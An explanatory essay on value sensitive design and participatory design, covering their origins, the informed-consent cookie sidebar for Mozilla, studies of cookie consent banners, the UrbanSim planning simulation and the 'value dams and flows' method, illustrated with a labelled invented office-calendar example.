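# Value sensitive design and participatory design: can human values be engineered into technology?

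## What are value sensitive design and participatory design?

Value sensitive design and participatory design are two ways of deliberately building computer systems around human values. Value sensitive design, which researchers in the United States have developed since the mid-1990s, accounts for human values throughout the design of a technology. Participatory design grew out of work that Scandinavian researchers did with trade unions in the 1970s. Its central idea is that the people who will live or work with a system should take part in designing it.

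Value sensitive design and participatory design both deal with the kind of problem an office calendar can create. Suppose everyone in an organisation keeps appointments in a shared online calendar that displays each one in detail. Managers and colleagues can easily see who is doing what, which helps accountability but makes privacy difficult, since a visit to the doctor is as visible as a sales meeting. The example comes from *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, a chapter in which Friedman, Kahn and Borning, the founders of value sensitive design, explain the approach at length.

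A value sensitive designer working on this calendar would identify the two values and look for a display that serves both, perhaps one that shows colleagues only whether a person is free. A participatory designer of the Scandinavian school would want the staff to help decide what the calendar shows and whether the office should have one.

### Values and stakeholders

Friedman and colleagues use "value" to mean whatever a person or group considers important in life, rather than what something is worth in money. This covers morning tea and nice manners as well as education and clean air. Nobody could design for all of that, and most of the work concerns moral values, those that bear on fairness, justice, welfare and virtue. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) includes this emphasis in its later definition, which covers whatever matters to people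 in life but gives most attention to ethics and morality.

*Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2003), an early draft of the founders' chapter, lists twelve values that computer systems often affect: privacy, informed consent, autonomy, identity, trust, accountability, freedom from bias, universal usability, human welfare, calmness, ownership and property, and environmental sustainability. It briefly defines each one. Privacy, for instance, is a person's claim or right to determine what information about themselves reaches others. The founders note that many other values, such as compassion, humour and friendship, could be added.

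A stakeholder is a person or organisation with something to gain or lose from a system. Direct stakeholders use the system or its output. Indirect stakeholders use neither, but the system still affects them. The founders' example is the computerised medical record. Designers have often considered insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses but thought too little about patients, whose privacy is at stake even though they may never use the system.

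One person can be both a direct and an indirect stakeholder. A city planner who uses a computer model to compare transport plans is a direct stakeholder at work, and an indirect one at home if she lives in the area the plans cover. The distinction is also separate from rank. Friedman and colleagues point out that assembly-line workers may be direct or indirect stakeholders and have no control over the system in either case. They refer readers to participatory design for ways to even out such differences in power.

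### Usability and moral values

A system is usable if it is easy to learn and use, behaves consistently, and recovers from errors. A usable system can still be objectionable. The usability specialist Jakob Nielsen imagined a program that catches benefit fraud by asking unemployed applicants a long series of personal questions and looking for inconsistencies in their answers. Applicants might find the program easy to use and still reject it as an invasion of their privacy.

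In the 2003 draft, Friedman and colleagues separate four ways in which usability and moral values can meet:

- A design can be good for both, as when an interface that users can adapt also gives them more autonomy.
- It can be usable at the expense of a moral value. A surveillance system that is a pleasure to operate is the obvious case.
- It can support a moral value at the expense of usability. A browser that asks for permission before it accepts each cookie (a small file that a website stores on the user's computer) supports informed consent, but the constant questions make it nearly unusable.
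- Usability can be a precondition of the moral value. A national election on voting machines is fair only if every citizen of voting age can work the machine.

The two middle cases are the reason to keep the ideas separate. A company that tested its products only for usability would approve the surveillance system and reject the cookie prompt, and it could not learn from the test results that it had made a moral choice.

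### What a feature can and cannot do

Designers can build values into technology only if its features make some difference to values. Friedman and colleagues, the founders of value sensitive design, hold that features make some values easier to realise and others harder, while actual use depends on users' goals. They call this an interactional position. They reject the view that designers inscribe values into a device that then carries them wherever it goes, and also the view that devices are neutral and social forces decide everything.

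Their example is a screwdriver, which is good for turning screws. People also use it to pry, poke and dig up weeds, but it works poorly as a ladle or a pillow. Its shape allows uses the maker never planned and rules out others almost completely. Video links between offices work in a similar way. Blurred images protect the individual's privacy, while sharp images give the group a better sense of who is present and what they are doing.

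If the staff who share the calendar start to enter their private appointments as "busy", they recover some privacy that the design made difficult. If their manager then insists on full descriptions, they lose it again, even though the software has not changed. A designer therefore cannot tell from the features alone which values people will enjoy in practice, so somebody has to look at the system in use.

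The Dutch philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven, whose view Friedman and colleagues report in the 2017 survey, holds that designers can express and embed values in technology. Taken literally, this is a stronger claim than the one the screwdriver example illustrates.

### Where value sensitive design came from

The worry behind value sensitive design dates back to the start of commercial computing. In the 1950s, the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that technology could help make society more just if people took control of it and stopped worshipping their gadgets. In 1972, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum complained that people had let technology determine which questions they asked. He said they asked whether something would work, but no longer asked whether it was good or whether anybody needed it.

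By the 1990s, researchers had extensively studied particular values in computing, such as privacy, physical safety and ownership. Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published a study of bias in computer systems in 1996. Friedman, the psychologist Peter Kahn and the computer scientist Alan Borning, all at the University of Washington in Seattle, founded value sensitive design because they thought the field lacked a general framework. They wanted designers to consider every morally important value from early in the design process until the system was finished. They also wanted to extend this work beyond the workplace to schools, homes, shops, online communities and public life. Their method combines conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, which designers repeat as they work.

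According to Public Sphere Project's *value sensitive design*, the approach centres on well-being, dignity, justice, welfare and human rights, and treats these as having moral standing whether or not a particular person or group upholds them. Its founders do not choose values by polling users, whereas participatory designers start with the people in the workplace and what they want.

Value sensitive design is still growing. The 2017 survey covered 14 methods, and the second edition of the main book, which the founders' Value Sensitive Design Lab announced for 2026, covers 22. Its aim is still practical. Tech Policy Lab's *Podcast explores value sensitive design with its creators* (2026) reports an interview in which Friedman described engineers who feel paralysed because they have little time and no training in moral philosophy. She and her colleagues wanted to give them a toolkit they could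 use quickly and confidently to build better, if not perfect, systems.

### Where participatory design came from

In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union decided to do its own research on the computer systems that managers were bringing into factories. Kristen Nygaard, a Norwegian computer scientist, pioneered this work with the union. Pelle Ehn, Susanne Bødker and Morten Kyng carried the idea into later union projects in Sweden and Denmark.

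Participatory design was openly political and was meant to strengthen the weaker side in the workplace. Bødker and Kyng (2018), in *Participatory Design that Matters*, recall that managers used the new computers as instruments of control, and that researchers developed participatory design to help workers and their unions influence how this developed. Ehn, in *Scandinavian Design*, writes that democracy at work would have to affect the power of owners to decide where the money goes, how the company organises production and designs its technology, how it plans and controls the work, and how much freedom workers have over their tools and pace.

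Ehn and his colleagues assumed that managers and workers had different interests, and they took the workers' side. They rejected the view that conflicts in a company are misunderstandings that good analysis can clear up. They called their strategy the collective resource approach because it aimed to build up the unions' own knowledge and bargaining power over new technology. *Scandinavian Approaches to Participatory Design* (2003) lists treating conflict as a resource among the tradition's principles, along with democracy and values in design.

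The case for participatory design was also technical. Skilled workers know things about their trade that a systems analyst will miss, so a design they have contributed to should be better. Ehn notes that designs by experts alone had too often proved unusable. A manager with no interest in industrial democracy can accept this argument, which helps explain why participatory design could spread to countries with much weaker unions.

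### Neighbouring traditions

Computer-supported cooperative work is the study and design of technology that helps people work together, such as shared documents and video links. Its main value is cooperation, and its traditional setting is the workplace.

Sociotechnical design treats technology and the organisation of work as one design problem, and aims for both efficient production and satisfying jobs. In Britain, Enid Mumford applied this approach to computer systems and involved users in designing them. The Scandinavian union researchers learned from the sociotechnical school and then broke with it. According to Ehn, local managers controlled most of the experiments in Sweden, and the unions gained little of the influence they had hoped for. He still considered many of the school's tools useful, but rejected its assumption that managers and workers wanted the same thing.

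"Values in design", a term associated with Nissenbaum, refers to research on how values enter technical systems and what designers should do about it. It is similar to value sensitive design, and researchers in both fields believe designers should raise questions of value early and explicitly.

### Collective agency

Collective agency is the ability of a group, such as a workforce, a community or a public, to form common aims and act on them, including by changing or stopping the systems it depends on. It differs from individual autonomy, which Friedman and colleagues define in the 2003 draft as people's ability to choose, plan and act in ways they think will further their own goals. For example, each employee might have full control over who sees their own calendar entries, while the staff as a group have no say in whether the company uses the calendar to measure their work.

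The Scandinavian literature contains a similar idea. In 1961 the Norwegian sociologist Sverre Lysgaard described the workers' collective, an informal defence organisation that forms among people who work near each other, under similar conditions, and see their problems in a similar way. It has its own norms about who is a good workmate and who is a traitor, and it shields the individual from management. Ehn thought that it had no formal power to change the workplace and that, because it only reacted to managers, it could not develop a programme of its own. Trade unions had formal power and could develop a programme, although he admitted that they were hierarchical and that their members' interests often diverged.

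To have collective agency, a group thus needs a way to decide on an aim and some power to carry it out, as well as a shared feeling. The founders' 2003 list of twelve values does not name this ability. Their definition of a value allows for it, since groups as well as individuals can consider something important, but a designer working from the list could easily miss it.

### Four marks of transferable engineering practice

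Engineers have established ways to find out whether a system is reliable. In the 2017 survey Friedman and colleagues want human values to stand beside reliability, efficiency and correctness, as a criterion by which people may judge a system poor and its designers negligent. That is a high ambition, and it makes it fair to ask of these methods what one would ask of other engineering methods. A transferable engineering practice has four marks:

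1. Outsiders can follow the method from its written description, without the founders at their elbow.
2. The method yields requirements that somebody can check. "The calendar respects privacy" is too vague for that. "Colleagues see only whether a person is free, unless that person chooses to share more" is something a tester can try out.
3. The results hold in use, after the researchers have gone home and people have had time to find their own ways around the design.
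4. People outside the founding group have reused the method.

This is a working test that neither tradition drew up, and a method may show some of the marks and lack others. It can also be difficult to apply. Friedman and colleagues say that their written methods give guidance which others can scrutinise and compare, but also that using a method takes "skillful performance" and that an expert will probably do it differently from a novice. The same is true of surgery, so the relevant question is how much the result varies with the person. Reuse is also hard to count. A Google Scholar search in October 2017 found more than 3,500 works containing the phrase "value sensitive design", but many of them may only mention it.

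Some participatory designers would reject the test itself, because they count a democratic process as a result in its own right. Ehn writes that democratic participation and the growth of skill are ends of the design, alongside productivity and product quality. On this view, a project that gave workers a real say achieved something even if nobody repeated it and the software was never adopted.

Bødker and Kyng's account makes it harder to attribute that position to the early projects. As they remember it, the researchers of the 1970s cared more about what design achieved for democracy at work than about the design process, and the methods that later became famous were largely a by-product. Those methods then spread, while the political aim faded as the unions grew weaker. So a participatory technique could earn all four marks and no longer serve its inventors' purpose. A separate question,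 at least as important for participatory design, is whether workers gained any lasting control over their technology.

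## How does value sensitive design turn a value into a feature?

Value sensitive designers turn a value into a feature through conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. A test with users can lead them to redefine the value and then change the software to match. An early project on web browser cookies used all three kinds of investigation. It is a useful example because economists have since measured how people make the same decision about cookies on today's websites.

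### The three investigations

In a conceptual investigation, designers work out whom a system affects, which values are at stake and what those values mean. They can do much of this at a desk, before any software exists. Friedman and colleagues use trust to explain why definitions matter. On their definition, people trust when they are vulnerable to harm from others but believe those others would not harm them. An American expert report on computer security, published in 1999, instead used "trust" for systems that perform correctly, securely and reliably. A team using the report's definition would look for faults in the machine, while one using Friedman and colleagues' definition would also ask what an online shopper can find out about the seller.

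In empirical investigations, designers study how people understand a value, how they rank it against ease of use, and whether their actions match what they say. Designers may use interviews, surveys, experiments, observation or even heart rate measurements. The founders also suggest studying organisations, including their motives, training, rewards and economic incentives.

Technical investigations focus on the technology itself. Designers may examine how an existing product helps or hinders certain values, or build something new to support a value. For example, one researcher built a notification service for colleagues who work together by computer. In its code, one person's wish for privacy overrides the others' wish to know what that person is doing. Studying how staff used the service would be an empirical investigation.

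### Informed consent, broken into parts

A cookie lets a website recognise a returning browser. A third-party cookie comes from a company other than the site the person is visiting, usually an advertising firm, which can use it to follow that person from site to site. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, reported that 59% of websites that collected identifying information neither told visitors nor asked for their consent. In a Harris poll that year, 88% of users said they wanted sites to ask.

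Friedman worked on this problem with the computer scientist Edward Felten and others. They began with a conceptual investigation, for which they drew on the Belmont Report, a set of American guidelines for protecting people who take part in research. They broke informed consent into five criteria:

- **Disclosure:** the person receives accurate information about the benefits and harms to expect.
- **Comprehension:** the person interprets that information correctly.
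- **Voluntariness:** nobody controls or coerces the decision.
- **Competence:** the person has the mental, emotional and physical capabilities to decide.
- **Agreement:** the person has a reasonably clear opportunity to accept or decline, and can withdraw at any time.

Of the five criteria, disclosure and comprehension concern whether a person is informed, and the other three concern whether the person consents. The criteria come from research studies, where a researcher asks a volunteer for consent once, before the study starts. A browser may receive dozens of cookies in an afternoon, and this difference later caused problems.

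### Five years of browsers

The team next used the five criteria to review how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, the two main browsers of the period, handled cookies from 1995 to 1999. Both improved over those years. Cookies became more visible, and users got more options for accepting or declining them and a way to see what a cookie contained.

In 1999, the browsers gave some information about cookies but still did not explain the possible harms and benefits of accepting a particular one. Internet Explorer users who wanted no third-party cookies had to decline them one at a time. Browsers could alert users when a site tried to store a cookie, but not when it tried to use one, or why. By default, a new browser still accepted all cookies without telling the user, as it had in 1995.

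This review is the part of the project that most resembles ordinary engineering inspection. Anyone with an old copy of the browser can install it and confirm the default. A second team could apply the same criteria and compare findings, though the two teams might still disagree about, for example, how much a browser must explain before a user counts as informed.

### The cookie sidebar

Friedman, Daniel Howe and Felten described their redesign in *Informed Consent in the Mozilla Browser* (2002). Mozilla was the open-source version of Netscape Navigator, so outsiders could change its code. The team had four design goals:

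1. Users should understand what is happening with a particular cookie at the moment it happens.
2. They should understand cookies in general, including the benefits and risks.
3. They should be able to manage their cookies.
4. All of this should distract them as little as possible from what they are doing.

The team worked through three prototypes. The resulting browser had a sidebar that added an entry each time a site set a cookie. Entries for third-party cookies were red and all others green. Users could ignore the list, glance at it, or click on an entry to open a window with information about that cookie and controls for managing it. The team called this "peripheral awareness" because users could notice cookies without stopping to answer a question.

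Tests of early versions also led the team to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, to their definition of informed consent. If a browser keeps asking people about trivial matters, they may be numb by the time an important request arrives. If the questions become an intolerable nuisance, people may accept or decline everything without thinking. The browser could then meet the other criteria even though its users were no longer making real decisions. Minimal distraction did not come from research ethics, and the team might have missed it if they had finished the definition before building anything.

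These tests were formative evaluations, which designers carry out during development to improve a product. Friedman and colleagues write in the 2003 draft that the results shaped the technical work and then validated it. "Validated" is a strong word here, because designers can use such tests to find where an interface gets in people's way, but not to learn whether anyone would still look at the sidebar after a month of ordinary browsing.

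### From value to requirement

The cookie project shows a team moving from a value to a feature, but another team might want a more explicit way to do it. The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed one in 2013, the value hierarchy. As Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, explains, it has three levels. Values are the most general. Norms state what it means to respect or pursue a value in a particular setting. Design requirements state what the product must do. Part of the cookie project would look like this:

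- **Value:** informed consent.
- **Norm:** agreement can be withdrawn.
- **Design requirement:** a user can delete any stored cookie at any time.

Designers can also start at the bottom, with the requirements, and ask what each one is for. The delete function exists so that users can withdraw their agreement, and consent would be incomplete if they couldn't. The same question works on products whose designers never discussed values. Someone who asked it about the browsers of 1995 might conclude that they accepted all cookies for convenience, because this let websites work without interruptions.

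The requirement in this example is easy to check. A tester visits a site, finds the cookie, deletes it and checks whether it has gone. But the test cannot show that the requirement was the right one. *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide to value hierarchies from the European digital farming project IoF2020, points out that the relationship between the levels "is not deductive". Designers have to use judgement each time they translate one level into the next.

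When designers translate a value into norms, they must decide which norms matter and whether they have enough of them. For informed consent, a norm that users can withdraw covers only part of agreement, and none of disclosure or comprehension. Voluntariness is even harder to specify. If a site refuses to work without cookies, one designer may think visitors are free to go elsewhere, while another may think the site is forcing them to accept.

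Designers can also disagree about which requirement follows from the norm. Deleting a cookie removes a file from the user's computer, but the website keeps whatever it has already recorded. One designer might accept deletion as withdrawal, while another could reasonably argue that withdrawal should include erasing those records. A browser cannot make a website erase them, so the team would have to accept a weaker requirement or seek a remedy outside the software. Both designers could write down a complete hierarchy and pass their own tests.

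A more far-reaching judgement comes before the first step, when designers decide how to understand the value. Van de Poel distinguishes three conceptions of privacy:

- As secrecy, it means that others do not have the information.
- As control, it means that people decide what to share, with whom and for what purpose. This is the conception that designers and lawmakers often express as informed consent, as in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law.
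- As contextual integrity, it means that information moves only in ways that suit the setting. Patients expect to share medical details with their doctor, for instance, but not with their employer.

Van de Poel uses a health app to show how much a design depends on how its designers define privacy. If they define it as secrecy, they collect as little data as possible and delete it after some time. If they define it as control, they build screens where users choose what to share and a database that records those choices. If they define it as contextual integrity, they first establish the norms for sharing and then design the app's data flows to follow them.

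A browser team faces the same choice. If it treats privacy as secrecy, it would probably block as many cookies as it could. If it treats privacy as contextual integrity, it might let a shop use a cookie to remember a shopping basket but stop an advertiser from using one to follow the shopper elsewhere. Friedman's team chose consent, which they thought protected privacy and supported autonomy and trust. This led them towards a design that gives users information and controls. Writing down the hierarchy cannot show that the choice was correct, but it lets critics see where the team made it and argue with it.

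### What happened to the sidebar

The 2002 paper expressed only the hope that the official Mozilla browser would include the changes. In the 2003 draft, the founders described the project as completed and called it a proof of concept. It is unclear whether the sidebar ever reached ordinary users, and there is no good evidence of how well it would have worked in daily use.

The written criteria lasted longer. Van de Poel's list of the 17 methods in the founders' 2019 book includes a "model for informed consent online". Other designers can apply such a model without using the Mozilla code.

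Mozilla's developers later made the Firefox browser and relied increasingly on protective defaults. In 2013 they planned to have Firefox block cookies from sites the user had not visited, using a patch by Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student. Consumer Watchdog, an American campaign group, reported that the online advertising industry was outraged. Mozilla delayed the change, saying the patch risked blocking some cookies it should have allowed and allowing some it should have blocked. The advertisers' anger does not prove that they caused the delay.

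Firefox began to block some tracking in 2015, according to Mozilla's *Firefox rolls out Total Cookie Protection by default to more users worldwide*. Enhanced Tracking Protection followed in 2018 and stopped companies on a maintained list from using third-party cookies. But trackers missing from the list could carry on, and a company could evade the list by setting up a new web domain. Mozilla's later Total Cookie Protection therefore restricts what all cookies can do.

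Firefox 70 later added a tool that looks more like the sidebar and shows users how many trackers are following them. But Selena Deckelmann, a senior director of engineering at Mozilla, warned that too much transparency can make things less clear and leave users to manage the problem themselves, according to AdExchanger's *Firefox Tool Shows Users How Much They’re Being Tracked*. Her worry is close to the one behind minimal distraction, though Mozilla did not necessarily take it from the earlier project.

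### Consent banners today

Most people now make decisions about cookies through a banner on a website. Regulators in the European Union, California and elsewhere require firms to obtain consent before they collect certain data, and many firms use banners to do this. Unlike the sidebar, which belonged to the user's browser and worked the same way on every site, a banner belongs to the website, which often earns money from the data it requests.

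Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, measured how much the design of a consent banner affects people's choices. They ran a randomised field experiment with 563 American Chrome users, recruited online and paid. Participants installed an extension that showed the researchers' own consent banners and replaced any banner the site already had. They first visited 20 assigned websites and then browsed as usual for a week. On each new site, the extension chose one of six designs at random. It passed the participant's answer on to the website where technically possible, so the choices had real consequences.

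The neutral design had separate buttons for accepting all cookies, rejecting the nonessential ones, and opening the settings. During ordinary browsing, people accepted all cookies in 61% of cases, rejected the nonessential ones in 14%, and closed the banner without choosing in 22%.

When the researchers hid the reject button behind the settings menu, rejections fell by 9.4 percentage points during ordinary browsing and by 17.8 points, from 24%, on the assigned websites. Hiding the accept button reduced acceptance by 43 points during ordinary browsing, mostly because people closed the banner instead. Changes to the order and colour of the buttons had effects of about four points at most. A rule requiring both buttons on the first screen would therefore affect people's choices more than a rule about colours, and it is just as easy to check.

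The results also suggest that people often don't understand cookie banners. In a survey at the end, 52% of participants believed that closing a banner meant rejecting cookies, while 22% believed it meant accepting them. American websites usually treat closing as acceptance, so many people who thought they had refused tracking had agreed to it, much as new users did in the 1990s when they installed a browser and didn't change its settings.

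The evidence on whether people consent out of habit is mixed. The researchers showed half the participants a banner at most once every 10 minutes and the other half at most once every 60 minutes, and found no significant difference in their choices. But over the week, participants became more likely to close banners without answering. Among those who accepted all cookies, about 22% said they did so for convenience. These findings are consistent with the fear that people disengage, but a week is too short to measure the effects of years of banners.

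In *Farronato, Fradkin and Lin “Designing Consent”*, her comments on the study at a Federal Trade Commission event, Jin (2026) asks whether so many people accept cookies because they want the benefits or because they fear losing convenience if they refuse. The answer matters for the five criteria, because someone who expects a site to break may not feel free to decline.

### One choice for every site

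People could also choose once in their browser, which would pass their choice on to every site. None of the six banners in the experiment worked this way, so Farronato and colleagues estimated the effects with an economic model fitted to people's choices. They used it to calculate each arrangement's consumer surplus, a dollar measure of how well off it leaves people. Only the differences between these figures are meaningful.

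| Arrangement | Average user, dollars per week | Users who strongly dislike tracking, dollars per week |
|---|---:|---:|
| Common US banner: reject button hidden, closing means accepting | 2.03 | −2.63 |
| European-style banner: all buttons visible, closing means rejecting | 2.58 | 0.91 |
| All buttons visible, closing means accepting | 2.65 | −0.12 |
| The same banner, if users know what closing does | 2.89 | 0.60 |
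| One choice in the browser for all sites | 6.63 | 5.03 |

A single choice in the browser is worth about $3.70 a week more than the best banner, mainly because it saves time. Participants spent an average of 7.34 seconds on a neutral banner and visited about 53 different sites in a week. If every site had a banner and an hour of a person's time is worth $36, the banners would cost each user about $4 a week. In the model, even people who would like to give different answers to different sites are better off with the single choice, because they gain more from the saved time than they lose from a uniform setting.

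The table also shows why the average is not enough to choose a design. Among the banners that don't change users' beliefs, the one that treats closing as acceptance is seven cents better for the average user than the European-style one, but about a dollar worse for the estimated 18% of users who strongly dislike tracking. Economists can calculate both figures, but someone still has to decide whether a small gain for most people justifies a larger loss for a minority.

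There are other reasons to treat the dollar figures with care. Farronato and colleagues assume that the browser's own menu contains no manipulation and that everybody answers it. They also leave out the effect of one person's choice on others, although companies can use data about some people to infer things about others. Their description of the model also swaps the survey shares for what closing a banner means. This may be only a slip in the text, and it matters little for the time savings, but the estimates of what mistaken beliefs cost depend on those shares.

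People's stated preferences are consistent with the model. In the survey, 62% preferred a browser-level tool and 13% preferred to choose site by site. *Designing Consent* (Lin, 2026), a revised version of the study, adds a survey of the original participants, a separate American sample and a European sample, and reports similar attitudes in all three. This makes it less likely that the preference is limited to people who signed up for the experiment, but the survey does not test the browser-level setting in use.

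### Design, law and advertising revenue

Using value sensitive design, Friedman's team defined informed consent precisely enough to expose faults in two commercial browsers. They turned the definition into working software and recognised early that too many requests can undermine consent. But the method could not make anyone adopt the software or make websites respect users' choices.

Revenue explains much of what websites do. A company that sells targeted advertising has a reason to collect data and little reason to make refusal easy, and hiding the reject button is the most common manipulation in cookie banners. The people who design these banners may understand how to support informed consent. The founders of value sensitive design included economic incentives among the subjects of empirical investigation, so a value sensitive designer could have predicted the problem, but predicting it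 would not have changed the company's interests.

Companies can also respond to a better browser by changing their methods. Jin asks whether websites would get round a browser-level choice with new pop-ups or by fingerprinting, which recognises a device by its technical characteristics without a cookie. She notes that such changes followed when Apple began requiring apps to ask before tracking people. If that happened again, users would gain less from a browser-level choice than the model predicts.

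The law determines whether a company must ask for consent and what counts as an answer, but authorities within the European Union differ on how to interpret a closed banner. According to Farronato and colleagues, those in Italy and Sweden treat it as indecision, while those in France and Luxembourg treat it as refusal. A designer has to know which interpretation applies to write a checkable requirement for the close button.

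Legal force matters even more for signals that a browser sends on the user's behalf. An earlier signal, Do Not Track, relied on voluntary compliance and is now defunct. Its successor, Global Privacy Control, lets users tell websites not to sell or share their data, and privacy laws in 12 American states require companies to respect it. Schöni, Kubicek and Zimmermann (2024) likewise attribute the failure of past privacy efforts to their dependence on websites' compliance. They favour tools that users control directly, such as a browser extension that handles cookies, but add that such tools can be hard to use and that people often misunderstand how they work.

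Both approaches need good design, since people have to find and understand a setting before it can help them. But a user who declines every red entry in a sidebar is acting alone, and the company running the website can block her or find another way to track her. People have had to act together through their legislatures to make companies accept a refusal.

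## Whose values count, and how are conflicts settled?

Designers who build software for a legislature or a planning authority have to decide whose values it will serve, because the people who act together through such a body often want different things from it. Value sensitive designers working on UrbanSim, a simulation of city growth, committed the software to three values and left the public to argue about the rest. In another project, they surveyed a company's employees and dropped features that even a small minority strongly opposed. Critics inside and outside the approach have asked what entitles designers to make these choices, and several want them to adopt an ethical theory.

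### UrbanSim

UrbanSim forecasts how a metropolitan area will develop over twenty years or more. Alan Borning, the planning researcher Paul Waddell and their colleagues built it mainly to help planners make better-informed decisions, and also to make planning more democratic. A region might consider a rail line, a freeway or a growth boundary, which limits how far the city may spread. Planners enter each option as a scenario, a package of policies and investments. The program simulates how households, businesses and property developers would respond, and calculates the effects on land use, travel, resource consumption and the environment.

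Planners need a simulation because these decisions affect one another. A new freeway makes distant land easier to reach, so developers build houses there, and the new residents then fill the freeway.

The people in these disputes want very different cities. In the 2003 draft, Friedman and colleagues give ten examples of what stakeholders care about, including walkable neighbourhoods, affordable housing, open space, short commutes, property rights and minimal government intervention. The cookie project could concentrate on informed consent, but a team that built UrbanSim around any one of these values would have favoured some stakeholders over others.

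Borning's team therefore separated the values that the software would explicitly support from those that only some stakeholders hold. They committed UrbanSim to three:

- **Fairness**, and in particular freedom from bias. The simulation should not discriminate unfairly against any group, or favour one kind of transport or policy over another.
- **Accountability.** Stakeholders should be able to confirm that the simulation reflects their values, judge whether it is valid and decide how far to trust its results.
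- **Democracy.** The simulation should support the democratic process of planning.

The team concluded from the third commitment that the model should not favour or rule out any set of stakeholder values in advance. People should be able to say what matters most to them and judge each scenario by it.

They do this with indicators, figures that each summarise one aspect of a forecast. Examples are the acres of rural land that become urban each year, how much poor households live apart from others, and the shares of trips by car, public transport, bicycle and foot. A web interface groups the indicators under economic, environmental and social headings. A conservationist can look up rural land while a business owner looks up jobs, and both get their figures from the same forecast.

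The commitments also affected the engineering. The program needs a finer map to forecast walking than to forecast driving. A coarser model would have been easier to build, but it would have been no use to residents who wanted a walkable neighbourhood, and it would have favoured the car without anyone deciding that it should. The team also stored the results in a database separate from the forecasting models, so that programmers could quickly add an indicator when somebody raised a new concern.

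To be accountable, the team published the source code, bug reports and development plans. Automatic tests ran whenever a programmer submitted a new version, and a real traffic light in the laboratory turned red if a test failed. A copy of the light on the project's website showed the public the result.

The team also tested the forecasts against history. They started with 1980 data for Eugene and Springfield, Oregon, simulated growth to 1994, and compared the predicted and actual locations of jobs on a grid of 150-metre squares. The correlation, measured over a radius of one square, was 0.917, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is limited evidence that the forecasts would help planners, who mostly need to know where changes will come. Most of the jobs in 1994 were probably where the jobs had been in 1980, so a forecast of no change might also have scored well.

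### The limits of a neutral simulation

Somebody has to choose the indicators, and any concern they don't measure will be left out of the comparison. Treating every kind of transport alike is also a value judgement, and residents who want the region to favour buses may reject it. Many people who will live with a twenty-year plan are still children or have not yet moved to the region, so they have no part in choosing what to measure.

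More awkwardly, a homeowner who wants to keep poorer people out of the neighbourhood can use the segregation indicator as easily as a campaigner for mixed housing can. The designers commit themselves to a fair simulation and leave it to the political process to reject a wish like his.

By 2003, UrbanSim had been applied to the regions around Eugene-Springfield, Honolulu, Salt Lake City and Houston, and work had begun on an application for Puget Sound, the region around Seattle. Regional planning agencies for the Seattle area and the San Francisco Bay Area have since used versions of it in their long-range forecasts.

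There is much less evidence that UrbanSim made planning more democratic. An agency can use the forecasts without showing residents the indicators. Janet Davis later prototyped a system that shows residents how regional policies would affect their own household, a project Friedman and colleagues list in the 2017 survey. Davis evaluated the prototype, but only its use in a real dispute could show whether residents with such figures would get a different decision.

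### Value dams and flows

Unlike UrbanSim's designers, who could leave the final choice to elected officials, most design teams have to choose the features themselves. In 2007 Jessica Miller, Batya Friedman and two colleagues introduced a procedure for this, called value dams and flows. They were designing groupware, software that colleagues share, to help programmers at a large software company exchange knowledge and code. A programmer who asks a question on such a system may get help, but she also reveals what she doesn't know. The team had to balance privacy, anonymity and reputation.

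Designers first remove the value dams, which are options that even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly object to. They then favor the value flows among the remaining options, which are those that many stakeholders find appealing. The procedure works for rules as well as software, and Miller's team used it to refine both the system's features and the company's policy on its use.

Research teams have set the threshold for a dam at roughly 7 to 10% of stakeholders. Friedman and colleagues call this a heuristic and describe how to find a suitable figure as an open research question. For a flow, they specify only "a good percentage" of stakeholders.

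Giving objections more weight than wishes makes sense when people have to share a system. Employees who strongly object to a feature may avoid the system or work around the feature, and groupware is of little use if half the experts don't use it. Leaving out a popular feature usually does less damage.

After the company began to use the system, Miller's team evaluated the deployment. In a 2009 University of Washington course handout, *Integrating Technical with Other Investigations*, Borning and Friedman told their students that the project showed value sensitive design could succeed in industry. In the 2017 survey, the founders still wrote that the system's features and policies balanced the three values well. Neither account includes how many employees used the system, what they complained about or how long it lasted. The verdict also comes from people close to the method. Friedman was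 one of its inventors, and Miller had been a student in her laboratory, according to the 2019 book by Friedman and colleagues.

Other researchers have used dams where more was at stake. One team working on security for pacemakers and implanted defibrillators showed patients rough models of possible solutions, including a bracelet printed with the device's password, a barcode tattoo of the password, and the same tattoo in ink visible only under ultraviolet light. The team then used dams to eliminate the approaches that patients found objectionable. Another team, designing a phone safety app for parents and teenagers, used dams to work out when the app should not collect data about a teenager and pass it to the parents.

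### A worked example

Suppose that 200 employees rate four proposed features for the shared office calendar. All the numbers here are invented.

| Proposed feature | Strongly object | Want it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Show colleagues only whether a person is free | 2 (1%) | 130 (65%) |
| Show where each person is | 16 (8%) | 120 (60%) |
| Send managers a weekly count of meeting hours | 44 (22%) | 104 (52%) |
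| Suggest meeting times automatically | 6 (3%) | 84 (42%) |

The designers set the threshold for a dam at 10% and for a flow at 50%. They drop the weekly count for managers, although a majority wants it. They favour the free-or-busy and location displays. The tool that suggests meeting times remains an option, but they don't prioritise it.

If they lower the dam threshold to 7%, 14 strong objections are enough to rule out a feature, so they must also drop the location display, which has 16. If they lower the flow threshold to 40%, the tool that suggests meeting times becomes a favoured feature. Both changes happen without anyone in the company changing their mind, and both dam thresholds are within the range that researchers have used.

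The result also depends on whom the designers ask. Suppose the 16 people who object to the location display are all among the 20 field technicians, the only employees who work outside the building. Then 80% of the technicians object. But if the designers survey another 100 office workers and none of them objects, the 16 technicians make up only 5.3% of everyone surveyed, and the feature passes at either threshold. In a study with ten interviewees, by contrast, one strong objection reaches 10%, so any interviewee can veto a feature.

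Such differences between groups appeared in an early value sensitive design project. Friedman and colleagues tested a large screen that gave office workers a live view of the plaza outside their building. People who walked through the plaza appeared on the screen without knowing it. The researchers surveyed 750 of them, interviewed another 30, and asked the office workers some of the same questions. In the preliminary results, the office workers were less worried than the people in the plaza about the display of people's images, and more women than men in the plaza were concerned about their privacy. If the researchers had asked only the office workers, who benefited from the view, they would have underestimated the opposition.

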